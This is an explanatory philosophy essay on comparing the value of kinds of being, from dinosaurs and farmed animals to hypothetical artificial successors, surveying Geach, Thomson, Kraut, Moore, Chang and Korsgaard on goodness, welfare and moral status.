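# Can one kind of being be better than another? Comparing the value of humans, other species and possible successors

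## What could "humans are better than dinosaurs" mean?

The claim "humans are better than dinosaurs" compares the value of two kinds of being. Animal charities make similar comparisons between chickens, pigs and shrimp when they decide which animals to help. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) claim that an artificial successor could be better than humanity, and a few conclude that it should replace humanity. Philosophers disagree about which of these comparisons are true, and some doubt that all of them make sense. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "better", which can express several different claims.

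The large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago and never met a human, according to Ask Dr. Universe (2024), a question-and-answer column at Washington State University, but people have still seriously disparaged them. Moynihan's *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs* collects more than a century of insults, including a writer's dismissal of Triceratops around 1908 as one of "nature's unsuccessful experiments". In 1916 American peace campaigners toured major cities with Jingo, a papier-mâché stegosaurus, under the slogan "All armor plate, no brains, now he's dead!" Such remarks mix separate criticisms, that dinosaurs thought poorly and that they were badly built. The further idea that they rightly made room for something better is a judgment about the whole course of life on Earth, and a person could accept it while thinking Triceratops was superbly built.

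### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who says that humans are better than dinosaurs may mean any of the following:

1. Humans are better at some task, such as solving equations.
2. Humans are better specimens of their kind: a typical human comes closer to what a human should be than a typical dinosaur came to what a dinosaur should be.
3. Human lives go better for the humans who live them than dinosaur lives went for the dinosaurs.
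4. Humans have higher moral status, so that a human's interests count for more than equally large interests of a dinosaur.
5. A world with humans in place of dinosaurs is a better world.

One being can be better than another in one of these senses and worse in another. For example, we can compare a healthy adult Triceratops that has plenty to eat and no predator nearby with Maria, a mathematician with failing kidneys who is in pain most of the day. Maria is better at equations but worse at knocking over trees. Because of her kidneys, she is a worse specimen of her kind than the Triceratops is of its kind. Her life may also go worse for her than the animal's life goes for it. Someone who accepts all this can still hold that Maria has higher moral status, so that her pain counts for more than equally intense pain in the Triceratops.

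A possible successor to humans might be an artificial mind that outdoes them at every intellectual task. Suppose first that it works exactly as its designers intended but feels and wants nothing. It is better than Maria at mathematics and is a flawless specimen, but it would be odd to say that its life goes well for it.

Suppose instead that the successors do have feelings, and that each has a slightly worse life than a contented human, with 8 units of welfare rather than 10. If a hundred billion successors exist instead of a billion humans, their lives contain 800 billion units in total, compared with 10 billion for the humans. Someone who judges worlds by total welfare will call the successors' world better, even though each life in it is worse than a human life would have been. Conversely, human lives could go better than dinosaur lives did while humans made the world worse, for instance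 by keeping billions of other animals in misery.

### Good for, good of its kind, good simpliciter

Ordinary grammar marks some of these differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) sorts sentences containing "good" into several types. "That is a good knife" means that the knife meets the standard for knives. This is *good of its kind*, which the encyclopedia calls attributive, after Peter Geach, who argued that "good" always works this way. "It is good for him to talk to her" means that talking to her benefits him, which is the *good for* sense. "It is good that you came" mentions neither a kind nor a beneficiary. It calls a state of affairs good without qualification, which is known as *good simpliciter* or absolute goodness. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* describes a continuing dispute over whether value is always a matter of benefiting someone,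 always impersonal, or sometimes one and sometimes the other.

In claims about specimens, "good" means good of its kind, and in claims about how lives go, it means good for the one living the life. In the claim about worlds, it means good simpliciter, or good without qualification. Being better at a task is like being a good knife, because the task sets the standard. Moral status is different, since saying that a being has high status doesn't mean calling it good, and even a cruel person's toothache matters morally.

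Some uses of "good for" have nothing to do with anyone's interests, as when an outfit will not be good for a tan line (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Welfare* is narrower, meaning how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* groups theories of welfare into three families. Hedonistic theories identify welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theories with getting what one wants, and objective list theories with having certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge.

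A being's *capacity for welfare* is how good or bad its life can go, rather than how it actually goes. Rethink Priorities defines it as the span from the being's greatest positive welfare to its lowest negative welfare. A being's *welfare range* is the distance between its best and worst possible states at a single moment. Lifespan also matters, so a long-lived animal with a narrow range may accumulate more welfare than a short-lived one with a wide range.

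The word "can" needs some limit. Rethink Priorities imagines a god who gives a pig the reasoning powers of a superintelligent machine. The pig's life could then go wonderfully, but that doesn't help us assess pigs on farms. In a narrower sense, a pig that will spend its whole life in a crate "can" only live badly. But the crate is a tragedy because the pig's life could go much better, so this sense is too strict. Rethink Priorities proposes counting only the normal variation among typical members of a species. This rule fits artificial successors badly, because a being that can rewrite its own design may have no normal variation.

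### Why capacity for welfare and moral status come apart

According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being has *moral status* when it or its interests matter morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Many philosophers think status comes in degrees. A being's degree of status is then how much its interests count, regardless of how large those interests are. The philosopher Dick Timmer distinguishes two things that can vary: how strong a reason there is to protect a being's interests, and which of its interests matter in the first place. He argues that having more interests that matter is often a sign of higher status, but need not be.

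Rethink Priorities observes that conversations about moral status are often really about capacity for welfare. Suppose the successor can feel pains ten times as intense as any human's. Its capacity for welfare is then large, and its worst pain is very serious. But Peter Singer holds that pains of equal intensity and duration are equally bad whoever feels them. On his view, the successor has the same moral status as a mouse, though it has far more welfare at stake.

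Newborn babies are a plausible case of the opposite combination. Many people believe that a baby has the same moral status as an adult. Yet a baby does not yet have much capacity for things like knowledge and deep friendship, which may be the best parts of a life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from super-patients, which have superhuman moral status. The definitions allow a being to be one without being the other.

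Rethink Priorities calculates what it calls status-adjusted welfare by multiplying an amount of welfare by a number between 0 and 1 for moral status. In an invented example, a successor with status 0.5 gains 200 units of welfare and a human with status 1 gains 100, so the status-adjusted gain is 100 for each. A high total can therefore come from a large gain in welfare or from high moral status.

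Some moral theories, including Shelly Kagan's and Peter Vallentyne's, base moral status partly on capacity for welfare. If they are right, a greater capacity brings higher status. That link needs an argument, because it does not follow from the meanings of the terms. Rethink Priorities worries that such theories may count one advantage twice, since a being capable of richer goods can already contribute more welfare before we weight that welfare by status.

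Kagan treats moral status as separate from welfare to avoid a problem about whom to help first. Suppose human welfare can reach 100 and mouse welfare only 10, and compare a human at 10 with a mouse at 9. The mouse is slightly worse off, so anyone who thinks help should go first to the worse off must help the mouse, although it is doing nearly as well as a mouse can. Kagan avoids this result by giving mice lower moral status. Tatjana Višak instead rejects any theory of welfare that puts contented mice so far below humans.

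### Better in what respect?

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on comparing values, argues that a comparison is incomplete without a *covering value*, the respect in which one thing is better than the other. The full form of the claim is "*x* is better than *y* with respect to *V*." Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, but chalk is presumably better for writing on a blackboard. The respect may be stated or understood, but without one there is nothing to evaluate. Comparisons that don't involve value need a respect too. A stick can be longer than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. "Humans are better than dinosaurs" is incomplete in the same way, and the five claims above are ways to complete it.

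A speaker might reply that humans are better "all things considered". Chang treats such phrases as placeholders whose content comes from the situation in which someone has to choose. When a hiring committee compares candidates, the job determines which considerations matter. Nobody has had to choose between humans and dinosaurs, and it is not obvious what would determine which considerations matter in that comparison.

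Still, Chang argues that a covering value can exist without having a name. Saving a stranger from severe trauma is better overall than sparing oneself a small inconvenience, although no ordinary word covers both morality and self-interest. Chang infers that some value includes both, because otherwise this comparison would have no answer. A defender of overall rankings could try the same argument on kinds of being, starting with a pair so unequal that nearly everyone agrees which is better.

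When a proposed covering value does not apply to both things, they are *non-comparable* in that respect. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives the example of comparing the tastiness of rotten eggs and the number nine. Unlike a lamp, which could be tasty but isn't, a number is not the sort of thing that could be tasty, so the eggs are neither more nor less tasty than the number. Chang adds that the number may well be more pleasant to think about. Two things are non-comparable without qualification only if no covering value applies to both.

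With *incomparable* things, by contrast, a covering value does apply to both, but neither is better and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) takes its standard example from Joseph Raz. A person has to choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

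Chang accepts that reasoning but not the conclusion. She argues that two things can be comparable in a fourth way, besides one being better, worse or equal: they can be "on a par", as Mozart and Michelangelo may be in creativity. She therefore calls two things "incomparable" only if none of these four relations holds between them. Raz uses the broader definition, which leaves open whether parity exists.

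Both problems are more serious than the lack of a common unit, which philosophers call incommensurability. The ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, although they had no number for the ratio. Someone might likewise know that one life goes better than another without being able to say by how much.

The successor without feelings might have zero welfare, or welfare might not apply to it at all, and the difference affects how its life compares with Maria's. If its welfare is zero, and Maria's pain outweighs everything good in her life, then her life goes worse than the successor's. If welfare does not apply to the successor, just as tastiness does not apply to the number nine, then her life goes neither better nor worse than the successor's, because the two cannot be compared in welfare.

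### Three ways a comparison can fail

The comparison has no meaning if someone insists that humans are just better, not better in any respect, or picks a respect that does not apply to one of the two.

The question may also be meaningful but have no determinate answer. The choice between the two careers may be an example, and so may vague comparisons. If two balding men have slightly different patterns of hair, there may be no fact about which of them is balder. Chang distinguishes incomparability, where it is definitely false that either thing is better, from vagueness, where it is neither true nor false. John Broome argues that supposed examples of incomparability are really examples of vagueness. On either account, we can't truly say that one is better.

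Or the comparison may have an answer that we cannot find out. If a Triceratops felt anything, there is a fact about whether it enjoyed an afternoon's grazing more than Maria enjoys a proof, but we cannot learn that fact from the bones that survive.

It can be hard to tell ignorance from indeterminacy. One objection to Raz's example is that either law or the clarinet may really be the better career, and the chooser simply cannot tell which. Still, the distinction affects what evidence can do. Better evidence about dinosaur brains could reduce our ignorance, but it would not help with a comparison that has no covering value, and no discovery could settle one that has no determinate answer. Later sections place each argument about comparing kinds under one of these three failures: no meaning, no determinate answer, or an answer we cannot find.

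## Does "better" need a kind of thing to apply to?

Chang's covering values complete a comparison by naming the respect in which one thing is better than another. Peter Geach had argued earlier, in *Good and Evil* (1956), that "good" and "bad" need a noun. On his view, nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind, such as a good knife or a bad father. If he is right, "humans are better than dinosaurs" is incomplete without a noun, and it is not obvious which noun would complete it.

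The argument begins with Geach's distinction between predicative adjectives, such as "red", and attributive adjectives, such as "good". "This is a red car" combines two claims that people can check separately: that the thing is red and that it is a car. If Geach sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn in this way that it is a good car, because nobody can see that the object is good before knowing what sort of object it is.

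"Big" is attributive too. A big flea is not a big animal, even though fleas are animals, so "this is a big flea" can't mean that the thing is a flea and is big. Similarly, every tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act. "Good" relies on a kind of thing even when the sentence doesn't name one. Geach says that if you overhear "Seggie is good" and don't know whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog, you can't follow the conversation until you find out.

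The standards for a good human differ from those for a good Triceratops. A good Triceratops has sturdy legs, sound horns and teeth that can shear tough plants, but a human doesn't need horns to be a good human. Geach concedes that it is much harder to say what makes a good human, though he thinks it can be done. So when someone asks which of the two is better, we have to ask "a better what?" Neither "human" nor "Triceratops" can be the answer, because each noun applies to only one of the two animals. On Geach's view, the comparison has no meaning without a noun that covers both, so further study of either animal would not help.

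The flea example shows that this last step needs more support. A small elephant is bigger than a big flea. We need a noun to know what counts as "big", but we can say which of two animals is bigger without one, because both have a size. So "better" might work across kinds even if "good" always needs a noun, provided that things of different kinds share something we can compare when we call one better, as we compare size when we call one bigger.

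Geach gives a reason to doubt that anything ranks things of different kinds against each other. The traits that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good, and he compares "good" to "the square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet every number has a definite square. We can compare two squares because both are numbers. But knives and stomachs give us only two lists of traits, with no way to rank a trait on one against a trait on the other. Grammar alone can't settle whether some further scale would rank them.

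### Could "better" just express a preference?

One might avoid the problem by saying that "better" recommends things instead of describing them. This was roughly the view of Geach's contemporaries at Oxford, for whom "that is a good book" meant something like "choose that book". Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, identifies this expressivism as one of two major schools that the argument led Geach to reject. The other is non-natural realism, which was G. E. Moore's view. If the expressivists are right, "humans are better than dinosaurs" recommends humans, and a speaker can do that without any standard in mind.

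Geach replies that "good" is mainly a descriptive word. Someone who understands cricket but doesn't care about it can report that a wicket is good for batting. Calling someone a good burglar doesn't normally recommend him, though it might to a commando leader picking burglars for a special job. Calling something good guides a choice only when somebody wants a thing of that kind, as a museum short of exhibits would want a dinosaur.

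### Thomson's ways of being good

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999) reaches a similar conclusion in *Goodness and Advice*, but she doesn't require a noun. She holds that all goodness is goodness in some way. A thing can be a good fountain pen, good for use in making cheesecake, or good for Alfred, and a person can be good at chess or morally good. "Humans are better than dinosaurs at solving equations" is therefore complete as it stands.

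A defender of plain goodness might say that St. Francis and chocolate share the property of goodness but have it on different grounds. St. Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. Thomson replies that if they shared this property, we should be able to ask which of them is better. She thinks it makes no sense to ask whether St. Francis was better than chocolate, and concludes that they share no such property.

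In her later book *Normativity* (2008), Thomson adds that only some kinds of thing set a standard, so naming a kind doesn't always supply one. She calls a kind "goodness-fixing" if being a thing of that kind itself determines what a good one must be like. Toasters, tigers, physicians and beefsteak tomatoes all qualify, but pebbles seem not to. A pebble may be good for skimming across a pond or propping open a door, but nothing about being a pebble makes one pebble a better pebble than another.

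### Trying a wider noun

Humans and dinosaurs are both animals, but that may not be enough to call one a better animal than the other, because we usually judge an animal as a member of a narrower kind. A vet judges a mouse's health by what is normal for mice, and a normal heart rate for a mouse would be an emergency in a human. For the same reason, philosophers who believe in natural standards for living things usually draw them from the species.

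Geach notes that someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means, only how to find out. "Good animal" seems to be in the same position. We could find out what it means in a given case by asking what kind of animal is meant, but the answer would bring back the two separate standards.

The kind "sentient being", a being that can feel, is wide enough to include an artificial successor that has feelings. But knowing that a being can feel doesn't tell us what it ought to feel, or how much. The successor imagined earlier, whose pains are ten times as intense as ours, has more feeling than we do, but it would be strange to call it a better sentient being because of that. Chang argues more generally that having more of a quality is not the same as being better in respect of it. For instance, a person can be too friendly and be a worse friend as a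 result.

We could stipulate that a good sentient being is one with a large balance of pleasure over pain, but that standard would come from a theory of welfare, not from the noun "sentient being". It would also change the question from how good a being is to how good its life is. A chronically ill person may have far more pain than pleasure, and we would say that the illness makes her life worse without making her a worse being.

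The most promising candidate is "agent", meaning something that acts to achieve its aims. An agent can choose its means well or badly, so the noun seems to come with a standard. By that standard Maria, the mathematician with failing kidneys, is a better agent than a Triceratops, and an artificial successor might be a better agent than Maria. However, a skilled burglar is also a good agent. Being a better agent is a general version of being better at a task, and it doesn't depend on whether the aims are worth achieving.

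We might mean a moral agent instead, and judge agents by whether they are just and generous. Maria and the successor could then be compared, as long as the successor can act justly or unjustly. A Triceratops can do neither, so it would be non-comparable with both of them in this respect, and we couldn't use this standard to rank humans above dinosaurs.

### Kraut's case against absolute goodness

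The philosopher Richard Kraut argues against absolute goodness without relying on grammar. In his book *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), he accepts that "good, period" makes sense but denies that anything is good in that way. Nomy Arpaly's 2013 review of the same title describes how he compares absolute goodness to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning objects. Phlogiston turned out not to exist, and other concepts explained burning better. Kraut argues that "good for" and "good of its kind" likewise explain everything that people expect absolute goodness to explain.

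Pain is bad for the person who feels it, and that is already a sufficient reason to avoid it. If we add that pain is also bad, period, we seem to count the same badness twice. Kraut calls this the problem of double value, and he makes similar arguments about pleasure, knowledge, beauty and other things that people often consider good in themselves. If he is right, it is meaningful but false to say that either humans or dinosaurs are better, period, than the other.

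Kraut also objects on ethical grounds to the idea of absolute goodness. He imagines a mother who teaches her talented son mathematics because she thinks mathematical knowledge is good, period, without considering whether it will be good for him or anyone else. Kraut finds her cold. Arpaly doubts that belief in absolute goodness is to blame, since we expect parents in particular to care about what is good for their children. A mathematician who proves theorems for the same reason doesn't seem cold.

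Arpaly asks why it is good that people flourish, when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does. Water is good for crabgrass just as food is good for people, so "good for" alone doesn't explain the difference. Kraut could answer that we have reasons to help people flourish. Arpaly suspects that this is not enough, and it doesn't explain why we have more reason to help people than crabgrass. Anyone who ranks humans above crabgrass needs to explain that, whether or not the explanation involves absolute goodness.

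Kraut rejects absolute goodness but still compares kinds. He thinks that killing a person is worse than killing a mouse because a person has more to lose, and that a good human life is better than a good dog's life, even though we normally judge dogs by dog standards. Arpaly agrees that such lives can be compared, but balks at his further claim that a perfectly healthy human is healthier than a perfectly healthy dog. She also wonders whether his reasoning applies to smaller harms. If her cat has so much less in its life than she does, taking away its toy might be worse than stealing her fifth copy of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*.

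### Moore's two worlds

G. E. Moore thought that goodness is a property all good things share, a view that Geach, Thomson and Kraut all oppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he considered this property simple and unanalysable. His best-known argument that something can be good without benefiting anyone is a reply to Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human could ever contemplate it.

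Moore asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. He admits that we will never face such a choice, and that in practice effects on conscious beings would often matter more than beauty.

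If Moore is right, one thing can be better than another even if it is better for nobody. His example also suggests an answer to Geach. Perhaps the missing noun is "world", "outcome" or "state of affairs", and someone who says that humans are better than dinosaurs means that a world with humans is a better world.

Geach rejects this kind of answer in advance, saying that "event", like "thing", is too empty a word to provide a standard of goodness. Caesar's murder, he says, was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good or bad event. In Thomson's simpler case, my team beats yours, and I say "that's good" while you say "that's bad". She thinks the win is good for me and bad for you, and sees no further question about whether it was good. Danielsson, who defends Geach fifty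 years later, keeps to the strict rule that every meaningful use of "good" must have the form "a good such-and-such" or be possible to restate in that form.

We could still give "better state of affairs" a meaning by saying that one state of affairs is better than another when there is more reason to bring it about. Philosophers call this a buck-passing account, because it explains goodness in terms of reasons. Arpaly recommends it to Kraut, who wants to agree with Moore that the beautiful world is better. Kraut himself suggests that a world can be better without having more of a property called goodness, just as a box can be larger without having more of a property called largeness. Arpaly finds that analogy confusing.

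The buck-passing account gives "a better world" a meaning, but it leaves open what reasons there are to prefer one world to another. Moore would say that beauty is a reason by itself. Someone who thinks that every reason to produce a thing comes from its being good for somebody will find no reason to prefer one empty world to the other. Christine Korsgaard's view that value is always tethered to some creature suggests the same conclusion.

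In *Simply Good*, Tucker grants that the generic goodness Thomson attacks is incoherent, but denies that it is the goodness central to Moore's work. This defence still faces Geach's challenge, which is to explain why we should assume that "good" means anything when a philosopher gives it a special sense that is simple and undefinable. Moore's two worlds might help give it a meaning, since many people feel that they understand his question about them. But it is hard to imagine the worlds without imagining looking at them, and a preference for the beautiful one may come from that. Everyone can agree that it is more beautiful, and that comparison is already complete, so the dispute is over whether calling it "better" adds anything.

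### Mozart and a very bad painter

Some people may suspect that humans and dinosaurs are too different to compare. Chang's *Introduction* argues against this kind of suspicion, starting with the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Creativity has several components, such as originality and technical skill, and these look very different in a composer than in a painter or sculptor, so one might conclude that the two men's creativity can't be compared.

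Chang then introduces Talentlessi, a very bad painter. He has the same kinds of creative merit as Michelangelo, including some technical skill, but only to a tiny degree. She calls him a *nominal* example of creativity and calls Mozart and Michelangelo *notable* ones. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, even though Mozart's merits are musical and Talentlessi's are visual. So that difference in kind can't be what prevents a comparison between Mozart and Michelangelo.

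She also imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that a tiny improvement could make a painter impossible to compare with Mozart when the previous painter was comparable. If no single step removes comparability, then Mozart, who is comparable with Talentlessi, is also comparable with Michelangelo.

This second stage is more doubtful. It resembles the ancient puzzle about heaps. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain must still be a heap. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, acknowledges the resemblance but argues that it is misleading, while Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, discusses whether the argument is a version of that puzzle. Another objection is that Mozart seems to beat Talentlessi in every component of creativity, so we may be able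 to rank those two without knowing how much originality makes up for a given lack of skill. We might need to know that to rank Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither objection affects the first stage, which is enough to show that different kinds of thing can sometimes be ranked.

However, the argument relies on creativity, a value that clearly applies to both composers and painters. Chang herself gives a case where the test with notable and nominal examples fails. If only literary merit and merit as clothing matter, it makes no sense to say that *War and Peace* is better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms, even though the novel is a literary masterpiece and the bell-bottoms are poor clothing. Someone choosing between a book and a scarf as a birthday present has to compare them in another respect, such as what the friend would like.

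We can try the same test on an admirable human and a lame, half-blind Triceratops that can no longer feed itself. Many people would be willing to say that the human is better. If the only standards are those for a good human and a good Triceratops, "better" has no meaning here, as with the novel and the trousers. But people who make the judgment may mean something else, for example that the human's life is going better. Geach's argument leaves this possibility open, because it shows only that "better" is incomplete without a standard. Welfare could be that standard if a life can go well or badly in the same sense for a Triceratops as for a human.

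## Can anything be better without being better for someone?

In an emergency most people would save a human before another animal, and many conclude from this that humans matter more. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that this claim "makes almost no sense whatever", rather than that other animals matter just as much. She develops the argument at length in her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018).

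Korsgaard's premise is that nothing can be important without being important to someone, usually a person or an animal. Likewise, nothing can be good or bad without being good or bad for someone. So if people call humans more important than squirrels, we have to ask to whom. Humans matter more to humans, and squirrels presumably matter more to squirrels. Ranking the two without saying to whom would require a standpoint outside every creature's concerns, and Korsgaard thinks there is almost none. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski once asked her whether it would help if humans were more important to God. Korsgaard thinks that, without some further theory, this would show only that humans matter more to one other party.

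Korsgaard says "almost" because her premise still allows human good to matter more absolutely, if it matters more even from the other animals' point of view. For a Triceratops, the good of humans who lived 66 million years later would have to matter more than its own. She can imagine this being remotely plausible only on a teleological view, in which human good is the purpose that everything in the world strives towards. The old idea that dinosaurs rightly made room for something better seems to rely on such a view.

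People who think that humans matter more can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Korsgaard's premise that value is *tethered*, meaning that anything good must be good for some creature. The rest of her argument depends on this premise. They can say instead that humans simply matter more, without mattering more to anyone in particular.

### Where value comes from

One argument for the premise is a reply to G. E. Moore, who held that "good for you" can mean only two things: that something is good and you have it, or that it is good that you have it. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, rejects the first meaning using the example of a carrot. If carrots were good in themselves, and good for a rabbit because she has one, a carrot would be just as good for a cat if it had one. It isn't, because carrots meet a need that rabbits have and cats don't. She thinks the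 second meaning reverses the explanation. If we ask why it is good that a person has friends, the natural answer is that friends are good for her.

This shows at most that we can't explain "good for" in terms of plain goodness. Someone could agree about the carrot and still think Moore's beautiful, empty world is good too. To rule that out, Korsgaard needs an account of why anything is good at all.

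Korsgaard begins with tools. A good knife is sharp because its function is cutting, and a whetstone is good for the knife because it keeps the knife sharp. This is *functional good*. The knife has no point of view from which anything could be good. Following Aristotle, Korsgaard thinks that living things also have a function, which is to keep themselves and their kind in existence. Rain is good for a plant in the same sense as a whetstone is good for a knife, although a plant, unlike a knife, maintains itself.

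Animals also perceive the world and act on what they perceive. For this to work, an animal must find things attractive or unpleasant, roughly according to whether they are good or bad for it. A hungry animal enjoys eating and fears its enemies. It therefore treats its own functional good as worth pursuing for its own sake, which makes that good a *final good*. In Korsgaard's view, value came into the world when such creatures evolved. If dinosaurs experienced their lives this way, there was value in the world long before there were humans to recognise it.

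Like the knife, the imagined successor that feels nothing would have no final good, though repairs might be good for it in the functional sense. Korsgaard's account is about living organisms, so it doesn't directly cover a machine that has feelings. But a being has a final good when it experiences its own condition as good or bad, and it is hard to see why such a being would have to be made of cells.

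A biologist might object that evolution did not give individual animals the function of staying alive. Most animals age and die even if nothing kills them, and this may benefit the species by making room for new variants. The biologist might then ask why death is not part of an animal's good. Korsgaard answers that functions depend on a point of view. Staying alive is a function from the point of view of the animal that wants to live, just as knives are for cutting from the point of view of people who need to cut things.

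But she thinks animals can be wrong about what is good for them, as humans are when they crave salt and fat. If wanting something doesn't make it good, an animal's point of view can't fully determine what is good for it. Her solution is that a conscious animal has a self, and the animal's good is whatever maintains the body and mind that support this self. A leaner diet helps maintain them, while ageing doesn't. This answers the objection by basing the theory less on biology and more on what a self is.

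### Tethered value can still be absolute

Korsgaard denies that all value is therefore relative, with some things good for me and others good for you. Suppose a doctor could relieve the pain of Maria, the mathematician with failing kidneys. The relief would be good because it was good for Maria, but everyone capable of thinking about value might have to agree that it was worth bringing about. It would then be good from every point of view, which Korsgaard thinks is all that absolute value can be.

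According to Andrew Chignell's 2020 review of *Fellow Creatures*, she reaches that conclusion by starting from what we do when we choose. If I decide to plant a garden to grow vegetables, I treat having a garden as worth pursuing, and my only reason is that it is good for me. Other animals also have things that are good for them, so to be consistent I must treat their good as worth pursuing too, and so regard them as what Immanuel Kant called ends in themselves. She needs this argument because she can't assume that it is simply good when creatures get what is good for them, since that goodness would be untethered.

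Chignell doubts that consistency requires so much. Perhaps I treat my good as worth pursuing because it is mine, or because it is ours, in which case I needn't treat a dog's good the same way. Or perhaps moral standing belongs only to beings who can take their own good as a reason for others to respect it, which dogs can't do. In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023), Kahn similarly objects that we may value our animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being.

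Korsgaard replies that nobody could sincerely believe this. She thinks that anybody who was about to lose their reason for good, and could decide now whether they would be tortured afterwards, would care which they chose. But when Kahn asks students whether they should fear being tortured after their memories have been wiped, only a handful say yes. This is weak evidence because, as Kahn admits, losing your memories is different from losing your reason. His better argument is that Korsgaard's own earlier work made rational choice the source of all other value. If it is, an animal's good seems to have value only because some rational being confers it.

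If these critics are right, rational beings may have a special moral status after all. Humans would then have a higher status than dinosaurs, but a rational successor could have as good a claim to it as a human. It still wouldn't follow that human lives go better, or that a world with humans is better.

### Adam, Bella and the dinosaurs

In a footnote, Korsgaard lists consequences of her view that many people find hard to accept. On her view, we can't add up goods that belong to different creatures, because what is good for me plus what is good for you may be good for nobody. The good can justify only changes that leave nobody worse off. And if the goods in two states of affairs go to different creatures, we can't say which state is better.

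Korsgaard illustrates the point about adding with two people, Adam and Bella, who each have 6 units of happiness. Bella loves chocolate more than Adam does, so if we give her some of his, she rises to 9 units and he falls to 5. The total goes up from 12 to 14, and people who believe in adding goods would count this as a reason to move the chocolate. Korsgaard replies that the change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and that no one has all 14 units.

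The same reply applies to the hundred billion successors imagined earlier, whose lives contain far more total welfare than those of a billion happier humans. For Korsgaard, nobody enjoys either total, so the larger one doesn't make the successors' world better.

No individual lives in both a world of dinosaurs and a world of humans, so neither world is better for anyone than the other. Joe Saunders, reviewing *Fellow Creatures* in the journal *Philosophy*, quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that of two scenarios "with entirely different creatures in them, neither can be better than the other." On her view, "better" has no meaning here because there is no one for whom either world could be better. She is not claiming that the worlds are equally good, or that we lack the evidence to rank them.

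Saunders finds Korsgaard's view hard to believe. He imagines a world whose only living thing is a blobfish, and thinks our world is better because it has more individuals, species and diversity, and because it has humans. On her view, we can say only that our world is better for us and the other is better for the blobfish. Saunders calls this a worrying objection but acknowledges that Korsgaard accepts the consequence.

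The example mixes several things that might make our world seem better. Some people may be moved by its beauty and variety, as Moore was by his empty landscape. Others may be thinking of the many happy lives it contains, or of the fish's loneliness. Korsgaard can accept the loneliness as a reason, because it would be bad for the fish, if blobfish get lonely. But she can't accept that a world is better because it contains more lives, or more kinds of life, when nobody in either world gains by it.

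### Choosing a world to create

Her view seems to have a worse consequence, which is that we can't call one world better than another if no one lives in both. It would be very strange if we couldn't say that a peaceful world where everyone has enough is better than a crowded, violent one where most people are poor. Korsgaard now thinks that we can say this, provided that we ask which world someone should create.

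Korsgaard argues that anyone who creates creatures that can feel has a duty to make the best world they can for whoever gets created. This duty requires the peaceful world, which is also better for those creatures, even though we can't yet say who they will be. She compares this to the duties parents can have to their future children, whoever those children turn out to be. On her view, the world is better because a creator should choose it, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

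This doesn't allow anyone to destroy the crowded world and replace it with the peaceful one. Doing so would be better for nobody and worse for the many people who would die early. It also doesn't settle what should have happened to the dinosaurs. Korsgaard denies that there is any such thing as what should happen, because the universe isn't an agent and has no duties. She thinks we can ask only what we should do, or what we would do if it were up to us.

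Suppose a creator could have filled an empty Earth with either dinosaurs or humans. To do the best for whoever was created, the creator would have to know whether a human's life goes better for the human than a dinosaur's life goes for the dinosaur. According to Jeff Sebo's review of *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard thinks we generally can't make such comparisons, because there is no common standard for both lives. Music isn't good for an animal that can't appreciate it, so a life without music is no worse for that animal. She makes an exception for goods that both creatures need, such as food and water. The creator could therefore prefer well-fed dinosaurs to starving humans, but couldn't say whose lives would go better if both would thrive.

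### Why we would still save the human

Korsgaard still has to explain why most of us would save the human in an emergency. Her explanation is that creatures have selves to different degrees. A self is a point of view that holds together over time, and it becomes more unified as past experience shapes how the creature sees things now. This doesn't require memories of particular events. A dog that is often beaten becomes fearful or aggressive even if it can't recall the beatings. Animals also make friends, acquire tastes, and choose nesting places that they then return to.

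If death is bad because you lose yourself, an animal with less of an ongoing self has less to lose. Its death may therefore be less bad for it than a human's death is for the human. This could be a reason to save the human rather than the animal, even if both matter equally.

Pain is harder to judge, because a more unified self can reduce suffering in one way and increase it in another. An animal may suffer less than a human because it doesn't brood on its pain, or more because it can't tell itself that the pain will be over in a moment. Humans can also laugh at their pains. Korsgaard is less sure that unity affects how bad pain is, and she admits she is ambivalent about the whole explanation.

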